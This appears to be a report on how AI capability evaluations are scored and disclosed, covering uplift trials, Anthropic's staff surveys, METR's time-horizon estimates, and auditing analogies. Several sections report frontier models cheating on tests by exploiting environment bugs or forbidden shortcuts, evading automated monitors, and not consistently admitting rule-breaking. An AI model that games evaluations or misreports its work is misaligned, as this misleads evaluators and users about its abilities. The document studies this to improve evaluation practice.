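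The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

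Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, far higher than the rates they observed. They calculated that, at the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard approximation for a one-sided test, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

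The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model's assumptions are right. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

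The null result on the primary outcome doesn't establish safety. The data are compatible with a doubling of the success rate, and the participants probably weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models and better tools were already available when they published.

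The trial does not establish danger either. The range around the pooled estimate includes no effect and even some harm to performance, and the researchers chose the analysis afterwards. The cell culture results show how much the choice of analysis can matter. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among only those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Someone could quote the first comparison to reassure readers or the second to alarm them. The first is the safer guide, because people may drop out for reasons connected to the help they received.

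The tasks were also easier than a real project in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A gain on these tasks would not show that a novice could complete a real project alone.

Still, the trial provides evidence about large effects. If somebody had decided in advance that only a fivefold average increase would matter, an upper limit of 2.62 would be good evidence against an increase that large for these models and similar novices. Hong and colleagues write that the models did not "substantially increase" novice completion, and whether that is justified depends on what counts as substantial. They designed a superiority trial, which tests whether one group does better than the other. Researchers running a trial to rule out danger would set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand,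 and the trial would succeed only if the whole interval fell below it.

### Anthropic's survey and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development as "very low". The concern is that a model might take over researchers' work and advance fields such as weapons or AI itself faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic based the rating on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

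Anthropic's tests could no longer do much to support the conclusion that the model was below the company's threshold for AI research. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another suite, Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613. That score did not show that the model had the capability, but Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that it didn't. In its policy log at the time, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold increasingly depended on subjective judgements.

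Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR reviewed this section of the report with access to the survey questions and other private material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that five of the 16 respondents first gave a more worrying answer than the lowest option. Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It told METR that one of them had clearly been answering a different question, but that person never directly answered the intended one. METR's more accurate summary was that fifteen people thought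 the chance was below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one when it wrote "none".

One answer out of 16 would not have changed the survey's outcome. METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was a chance below 50%, so if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have received 16 reassuring answers. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

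A larger sample would not fix this, because the survey measures employees' opinions and not the model's ability. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, the zero-success formula would only put an upper bound of 17% on the share of employees who disagree. METR considered the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answer options a significant one. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, it also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. The survey's title and its wording about capabilities "we don't expect to see" may also have nudged people towards low answers, though METR considered this minor.

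The argument also had gaps in coverage. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, which METR thought was probably right but wanted evidence for. METR also pointed out that models could speed up AI progress dramatically without replacing researchers entirely, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already covered dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, but the survey question about replacing an entry-level researcher could not rule out dramatic acceleration.

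METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own measurements of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the measurements, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR "would likely disagree with the report's conclusion". A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed this weakness in the report's evidence.

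METR published two versions of the review and recommends reading the original, which covers Anthropic's report as it stood on April 27, 2026. The updated version drops the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic's policy log, last updated on May 26, lists no such correction, but the log mainly records policy changes, and the company may have corrected the report without noting it there. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review. METR says Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to limit such powers to redactions in future.

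Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to a Webull news item, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so for the August report.

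## Scoring runs that are missing, failed or disqualified

The calculations in the previous section count every run as a genuine success or failure. In practice, a server may crash, or a model may refuse the task, run out of time or exploit a flaw in the test. The evaluator has to decide how these runs affect the score, and that decision can change the result far more than random variation does.

### Dropping bad runs

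Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each. It succeeds at 50, fails at 30 and exploits flaws in the other 20, so the evaluator disqualifies those runs. The model's score is 50% if the disqualified runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if the evaluator drops them.

Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have solved those 20 tasks legitimately at the same rate as the other 80. But if the model mostly exploits flaws when it can't find a legitimate solution, it would have failed most of the dropped tasks, and 62.5% is too high. Dropping refusals can instead make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, for example if it refuses the questions about pathogens that it knows most about.

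### Why the runs are missing

In the 1970s, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when analysts can safely ignore why data are missing. Runs are "missing completely at random" if the cause has nothing to do with the task or the result, for example if an evaluator accidentally deletes a random batch of files. Dropping them makes the score somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

Runs are "missing at random" if the chance of losing one depends only on things the evaluator can observe, such as the length of the task. Dropping these runs can bias the score, but the evaluator can correct for it. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are short and half are long. On the short tasks, the model has 40 successes, 8 failures and 2 disqualified runs. On the long tasks, it has 10 successes, 22 failures and 18 disqualified runs. Its success rate in the usable runs is 83.3% for short tasks and 31.3% for long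 ones. Because the two groups are the same size, the corrected score is the average of these rates, 57.3%. The uncorrected score, 50 successes in 80 usable runs or 62.5%, is too high because most of the dropped runs were on long tasks.

Runs are "missing not at random" if the chance of losing one also depends on the result it would have produced. If the model exploited flaws in the long tasks it found hardest, even 57.3% is too high, and correcting for task length can't fix that.

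The same kind of problem can fall into different categories. A crash is probably related to the model's ability if the model's faulty code caused it, but may not be if the cause was a network outage. Time-outs are usually related to the result, because a struggling model takes longer. Refusals and exploits often are too, since both depend on how the model responds to a particular task. An evaluator cannot identify the category from the scores alone, because the results that would settle it are missing. Logs and transcripts can help, but they show what happened in a run, not what would have happened without the problem.

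Whether a run counts as missing depends on the claim being tested. A run that times out after two hours is a failure if the claim is that the model can finish the task within two hours, but its result is unknown if the claim is about what the model could do with more time. A refusal is a valid result in a test of the public product, but it is missing data in a test of the model's underlying knowledge.

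### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to analyse incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing results. Let q be the share of runs that are missing, s the success rate in the remaining runs, and x the unknown rate at which the missing runs would have succeeded. The true success rate is then:

(1 − q)s + qx

The evaluator knows everything in this formula except x, which must be between 0 and 1. Setting x to 0 counts every missing run as a failure and gives the lower bound, (1 − q)s. Setting x to 1 counts every missing run as a success and gives the upper bound, (1 − q)s + q. In the example, q is 0.2 and s is 0.625, so the true rate is 0.5 + 0.2x, which is between 50% and 70%. Dropping the missing runs is equivalent to setting x to 0.625. Filling each gap with the last value observed for an earlier model assumes that nothing has changed.

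The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing runs. Testing the model on 10,000 tasks would leave it at 20 percentage points if the model still exploited 20% of them. With only 100 tasks, chance adds more uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60% if the disqualified runs count as failures, and about 60% to 78% if they count as successes. An evaluator who wants to allow for both problems should report a range of 40% to 78%.

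The bounds show whether the missing runs matter to a decision. If a developer has said that it will add safeguards when a model scores 80%, nobody needs to settle how to score the 20 runs, because the whole range is below that threshold. If the threshold is 60%, the decision depends on whether the model could have solved at least 10 of the 20 tasks legitimately, and reviewers can discuss whether that is plausible. The missing run hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, one of which a fault cut short, because the bounds are 91.7% and 100%.

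These bounds are only valid if the evaluator has found all the bad runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI flagged cheating in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs in its cybersecurity tests of five models. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor catches only four out of five exploits, the 20 disqualified runs in the example imply about five more. If those five are among the 50 apparent successes, the lower bound should be 45%. Evaluators can't rely on asking the model either, because the models AISI questioned did not consistently admit to breaking the rules.

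### How METR measures a time horizon

The choice matters even more when an evaluator uses the results to extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That figure is the human expert's working time, and agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

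METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and for the rest it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

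log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes, h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

METR's human times also leave out the runs of people who failed. If those people would have needed longer than the ones who succeeded, the tasks look shorter than they are, and so do the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. This is one blogger's reanalysis, and AI wrote almost all of the code. But METR thinks its times may be too long, because the people it hires know less about each task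 than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

A greater difficulty for the newest models is that the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate for it, about 12 hours, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

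As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 30 hours. If the model instead succeeds at 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 1,800 hours. With only five tasks at that length, reclassifying one of them could move the estimate from 30 hours to 1,800.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4

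METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and OpenAI had the right to review the report. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Its standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures. Because this rule greatly affected the result, METR also published two alternatives.

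| Treatment of disqualified runs | Score in the 100-task example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 62.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | over 270 hours | none given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rank also depends on how its cheating attempts are scored. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol was behind it if the attempts counted as failures and might have been far ahead if they counted as successes.

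METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate of 11.3 hours depends on METR detecting the cheating and on its decision to count those runs as failures. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that decision, which is why it excludes both other estimates. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range that the suite can measure reliably. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data gave no useful upper limit.

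METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. AISI's results are consistent with this. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.4. A cheating rate measured in one test may therefore not carry over to another.

METR still judged the risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

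This evidence is weaker than a good test would have been. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a trend predicts how a typical new model will perform, so it is least useful for spotting an exceptional one. But METR's conclusion required much less precision than estimating a time horizon does. METR didn't need to know whether the horizon was 11 or 71 hours if it had good reason to think the model was not far ahead of others that couldn't automate AI research either.

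GPT-5.4 is a milder case because both of its estimates are within the range METR's suite can measure. In OpenAI's account, its estimated horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6. Someone who thinks GPT-5.4 could have solved some of the disqualified tasks legitimately would put its horizon between those figures, which is still fairly informative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest.

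### Choosing a rule

An evaluator can decide before the test how to score missing, failed or disqualified runs, and keep to that rule whatever happens. METR's standard method does this. To decide which runs to disqualify, automated tools and staff flag suspicious ones, then several human reviewers check them and settle the scores. Like a preregistered cut-off, a fixed rule stops the evaluator from adjusting the score afterwards, and it makes models easier to compare. The rule needs to be specific because a model may attempt a forbidden shortcut, abandon it and then solve the task properly, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that run should count.

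A fixed rule can still produce a number that nobody should rely on, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the plan's conditions for an inconclusive finding should also cover disqualified runs. One sensible condition is that the worst-case bounds fall on different sides of the threshold.

Publishing the result under every treatment shows readers how much it depends on the treatment chosen. The main disadvantage is that people can quote whichever figure suits them, so the evaluator should explain which one, if any, supports the conclusion. The evaluator should also report the number of disqualified runs, so that readers can calculate their own bounds for a simple success rate. METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gives the three estimates but not the number of cheating attempts, so readers cannot tell how many runs account for the difference between the estimate of 11.3 hours and the one of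 more than 270 hours.

Rerunning works well for crashes unrelated to the model, and METR often restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. It works less well for exploits. Suppose that on every task a model has a 50% chance of a genuine success, a 30% chance of a genuine failure and a 20% chance of a disqualified run. An evaluator who repeats each disqualified run until it produces a valid result will get an average score of 62.5%, the same as if they had dropped the disqualified runs. Rerunning therefore makes the data set look complete without removing the bias.

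To learn something new, the evaluator has to fix the flaw and should then repeat all the runs on that task, including the apparent successes, since some of those may involve exploits that nobody noticed. This takes extra time, and METR's evaluations already typically take at least one to two weeks, which may be too long if the developer is about to release the model.

If a task can't be fixed, the evaluator can replace it. The evaluator should remove some tasks regardless of how any model behaved. In AISI's tests, one of the more serious incidents of cheating happened on a task that AISI had misconfigured and that no model could have solved, so a failure on it wouldn't have measured ability either. But the evaluator has to remove a task for every model, because removing it only for the model that exploited it amounts to dropping bad runs.

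New tasks can also extend the range of a test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

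A human grader may notice a worthless answer that an automatic scorer would accept. But human grading is slow and partly subjective, and the times for the longest tasks are estimates. New tasks also make scores harder to compare with earlier ones. When METR expanded its suite for the previous version of the time horizon, it re-evaluated models on the new tasks to keep the results comparable.

### Whether exploits should count as failures

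Counting exploits as failures may understate what a model can do. A model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Finding and using a flaw also takes skill, and in some fields, such as cybersecurity, that skill is close to the one being tested. A real attacker doesn't have to follow the evaluator's rules. When a test is meant to rule out a danger, underestimating a model's ability is riskier than overestimating it.

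Counting exploits as successes can instead overstate a model's abilities, because a program that only appears to work is a failure for someone who needs working software. AISI warns that cheating can distort evaluations in this way and can mislead users who can't easily check the model's output.

The evaluator should therefore choose the treatment that makes the intended claim harder to support. They should count disqualified runs as failures when trying to show that a model has a capability, and as successes when trying to show that it lacks one. In the 100-task example, an evaluator could claim that the model solves at least 40% of such tasks, or that it solves fewer than 80%, because each claim holds under the treatment less favourable to it. An evaluator using METR's test to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to use the figure of more than 270 hours.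 The test could not rule out that level of autonomy, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

An evaluator can disqualify a run from the main score because the model used an exploit, and still report the exploit as evidence of skill in the wider assessment. In a cybersecurity test, for example, a model that breaks into a part of the system that wasn't meant to be a target has shown something about its hacking ability, even if it never completed the assigned task.

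## Withholding a result and explaining why

METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon while warning that none of them was robust. It could have withheld all three. An evaluator may withhold a result because it is unreliable, because its details could help somebody cause harm, or because a contract or commercial interest prevents publication. The public needs a different explanation in each case. Readers may learn little about the model from an unreliable result, but a result withheld for either of the other reasons may be sound and might change a reader's mind. If a developer writes only "results not disclosed", readers have to guess the reason.

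### Whether to publish an unreliable number

The main argument for withholding an unreliable number is that readers drop the warnings that come with it. In a METR (2026) post about the limits of time horizons, a researcher who helped write the original paper said that many people overstate how precise METR's measurements are. One example was Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The claim about readers is one person's impression and not the result of a study, but it followed nine months of public reaction to the figures.

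Other people also build on published numbers. According to the same post, the AI Futures model's forecast for the arrival of an automated coder can shift between 2028 and 2050, depending on how sharply the growth of time horizons accelerates. There is little data on that acceleration, so an inflated estimate for the newest AI model could easily be mistaken for evidence of it.

The main argument against withholding a result is that readers cannot tell a failed test from a bad result. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". Its web page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR explains that it has limited capacity, sometimes skips releases, and may take a long time to publish a measurement, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. These explanations are general,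 and a line about each model would let readers know whether, for example, METR never tested GPT-5.5, was still checking the runs, or had an estimate it didn't trust.

Withholding also gives evaluators a lot of discretion, which can bias the published results even if the evaluators are honest. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, ten with alarming results and ten with reassuring ones, and three tests in each group have a serious fault. If the developer looks for faults only when a result is alarming, it will withhold three alarming results and publish the other seven, along with all ten reassuring ones. It would have a good reason for each result it withheld, but the published results would still make the model look safer than the evidence does. The developer should therefore decide in advance what makes a result unreliable and check every test the same way.

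Some results are too flawed to publish, such as a score from a test with a wrong answer key. The evaluator can withhold the score but should still publicly report that the test took place, what went wrong, and which conclusion the test can no longer support.

### A range, a bound or an inconclusive finding

When a result is weak but still informative, an evaluator can publish a less precise estimate than a single number. METR did this after testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours because only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a human that long.

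"At least 16 hours" means that METR's best estimate is above the limit of what its suite can measure well. The interval begins at 8.5 hours, so the data are compatible with a true horizon of 10 hours. A lower bound of 8.5 hours would be firmer, and METR has more data there. According to METR (2026), 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or longer, so 26 of them take between 8 and 16 hours. METR could have avoided seeming to guarantee 16 hours by writing that its best estimate was above 16 hours and that anything from 8.5 to 55 hours remained plausible.

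Whether the result is useful depends on the decision. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours, it should apply them, because the whole interval is above that threshold. If the threshold were 40 hours, the result would not show whether the safeguards were required. METR said its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones.

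A range gives readers more information than a bound, but they may remember only its midpoint or whichever end suits them. A range also usually leaves out disputes over scoring, like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

An inconclusive finding is harder to misquote because it has no headline number. Reporting one makes sense when fixing a fault or settling a scoring dispute could completely change the result. Calling Mythos Preview's result inconclusive would have wasted useful evidence, since the test gave good reason to think the model's horizon was above eight hours. An evaluator can still put the data behind an inconclusive finding in an appendix, where specialists can examine it without mistaking it for the main result.

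### Anthropic's productivity survey

Anthropic's system card for the same model described a staff survey about it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for seeming to claim a fourfold gain in productivity without explaining what that meant. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. But it published almost nothing about the survey's details, such as the exact question or how long people spent answering.

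A fourfold gain could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last measure can overstate the benefit, because people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

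Redwood calculated what the first meaning would imply. In its simple model, the speed of AI research is L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how much faster people work and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C doesn't change, research is about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). That is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration.

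The answer is sensitive to the exponent on L. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speeds of about 1.3 and 2.1. The survey figure could therefore fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold, even if everyone agreed on what it meant. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, whereas under Redwood's model, people would need to work only about 5.3 times as fast. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast.

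Redwood advised Anthropic to publish details of the survey and to say so if it was low-effort or not very meaningful. Redwood thought Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out of future system cards if it didn't think they were informative. Ideally, a third party would run the surveys instead.

Explaining the survey is better here than leaving it out. Redwood considered it almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview was speeding up AI research, and most outsiders could not test the model themselves. If Anthropic leaves out a future survey, it should still say that the survey took place and explain why it gave the results no weight. Otherwise, it could report only the surveys with convenient answers.

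### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have standard wording for this problem. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires a "modified opinion" when an auditor can't obtain enough evidence about a company's accounts. The type of opinion depends on whether the auditor has found an error or can't rule one out, and on how much of the accounts it could affect. An effect is "pervasive" if it goes beyond particular items, could involve a substantial part of the accounts, or concerns something fundamental to understanding them.

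| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor issues an adverse opinion to report that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer to report not knowing whether they are. Qualified opinions are also worded differently in the two cases. An auditor who found an error approves the accounts "except for the effects" of that error, while one who lacks evidence writes "except for the possible effects" of the gap.

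To disclaim an opinion, the auditor must state that it expresses none and explain why it could not get the evidence. It cannot say in the report that it audited the accounts, only that the company engaged it to do so. It must also describe any other problem it knows about that would have required a modified opinion, so it can't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting an error it has found. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version of the standard, also requires the auditor to modify its opinion when evidence is missing.

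Sometimes evidence is missing because the company's managers have restricted the auditor's access to it. The auditor must first ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must normally tell the people who oversee the company and look for the evidence elsewhere. If it still cannot get enough evidence, and the gap could have pervasive effects, it must withdraw from the audit where the law and circumstances allow, or else disclaim an opinion. An AI evaluator that never received a version of the model without safeguards could follow the same steps.

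Suppose a developer plans to conclude that its model is below all its capability thresholds, but the simulated network it uses to test cyberattacks breaks. If other strong tests cover most of the same skills, the developer could issue a qualified conclusion: "Except for the possible effects of the missing network test, the evidence supports our conclusion." If the network test was the main evidence about the model's most worrying capability, the developer should state that it is not drawing an overall conclusion.

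One auditing rule would need to change for AI. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would conflict. But a sound biology test is still useful when a cyber test doesn't produce a reliable result. The developer should publish the biology result without using it to suggest that the model is safe overall.

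Auditors also judge accounts against an agreed reporting framework, which AI evaluators lack. Without one, a developer that reviews its own tests could call almost any gap "not pervasive". It should therefore state, before testing, which tests it needs to reach a conclusion.

### What the Preventive Services Task Force tells doctors

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that advises doctors on services such as screening. It issues an "I statement" when evidence is lacking, poor or conflicting, according to USPSTF's *Identifying Evidence Gaps*. In March 2025, for example, it found insufficient evidence to judge the benefits and harms of screening for food insecurity in primary care, as HealthDay's *USPSTF* (2025) reported.

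The panel used to call these "I recommendations". Doctors pointed out that the recommendations didn't recommend anything, and some reportedly called them "worse than useless". Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues described the panel's response in a 2009 paper. At a 2005 workshop, the panel considered whether to "nuance the I" by suggesting that doctors should or shouldn't offer a service despite the weak evidence. It rejected the idea because doctors might then routinely offer services without even moderate certainty that the services did more good than harm. It renamed the recommendations "statements" and decided to give doctors other information to help them choose.

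That information covers how much suffering the service might prevent, how much harm it might do, how much money and time it takes, and what other doctors currently do. The panel doesn't combine these into a verdict. When firm evidence is lacking for both, a doctor might skip routine skin cancer checks because they take time from other care, but still measure teenagers' blood pressure because it adds little work to a normal check-up.

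GRADE, another system for grading medical recommendations, has no category for insufficient evidence and always produces a weak or strong recommendation for or against a treatment. Petitti and colleagues suggest that a patient who is already ill needs a decision, while a healthy person can reasonably go without an unproven preventive service. An AI developer with a release date also needs a decision, but its evaluator can still report a failed test as inconclusive. The evaluator can also describe how severe the harm could be, the downsides of delay or extra safeguards, and whether similar models are already available.

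The Task Force also describes the research that would help fill each gap. For scoliosis screening in adolescents, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements* lists controlled studies comparing screened and unscreened groups. METR gives a similar explanation for not reporting time horizons at a 99% success rate. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. This gives other researchers a target and makes clear that METR isn't hiding an existing result.

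### Proposals for audits of AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers undergo audits similar to those of financial companies, with independent auditors checking their safety claims using non-public information. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors would rely more on what the company told them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The first level is the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

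An assurance level shows how deeply the auditors looked, but it doesn't replace a statement about a particular gap, because a thorough audit could still include one broken test. The proposal also calls for reports with a standard structure that covers the scope, conclusions, reasoning and conditions under which the findings hold. Auditors and companies could publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Companies could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence over the conclusions.

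### Dangerous details

A sound test can still produce details that nobody should publish. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests three levels of disclosure for biological tests. It says a public report should normally include the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. The report should also give example tasks without hazardous details.

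Developers could share the full threat model and detailed methods with trusted groups, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. They should share specific vulnerabilities, such as a reliable way to make a particular model provide hazardous information, only with those who need to act on them. They could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

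Many experts argue for publishing elicitation methods, but the Forum found too little consensus for that and warns that publication may help people misuse models. Evaluators could instead publish how many hours they spent on elicitation or describe their general approach, since readers need at least that much to interpret a low score.

The Forum also lets the level of disclosure depend on the result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers might publish little more than its overall risk level. Some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the evidence. This is sensible, since a developer that wrongly declares its model harmless may take too few precautions, whereas the opposite mistake usually leads to too many.

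But a short report could then mean that the model is dangerous or that the developer did little testing, so the developer should normally still publish the overall finding and its main limitations. In rare cases, even the overall finding could reveal a new threat. The developer should then state that it has withheld a result for security reasons and name an independent body that has seen it, if that body agrees.

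### Contracts and publication rights

Outside evaluators often need confidential access to a model and may have to give up some control over publication to get it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. In one, an evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contract treats the outputs of non-public models, and any work the evaluator created with them, as confidential.

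A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. This applies to each version separately, so results from a version without safeguards could remain confidential even after the ordinary product is released. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for longer. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, and other evaluators may have different terms.

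One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by it might be unable to tell readers that the contract prevented publication. Before testing begins, while neither side knows the result, evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to publish a notice.

METR disclosed in its GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. The two organisations informally understood that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not conclusions about risk. OpenAI's legal rights were wider than that, as described at the start of this report. METR was free to publish parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public, but it warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. The warning is useful because a later evaluation could be censored even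 if this one wasn't.

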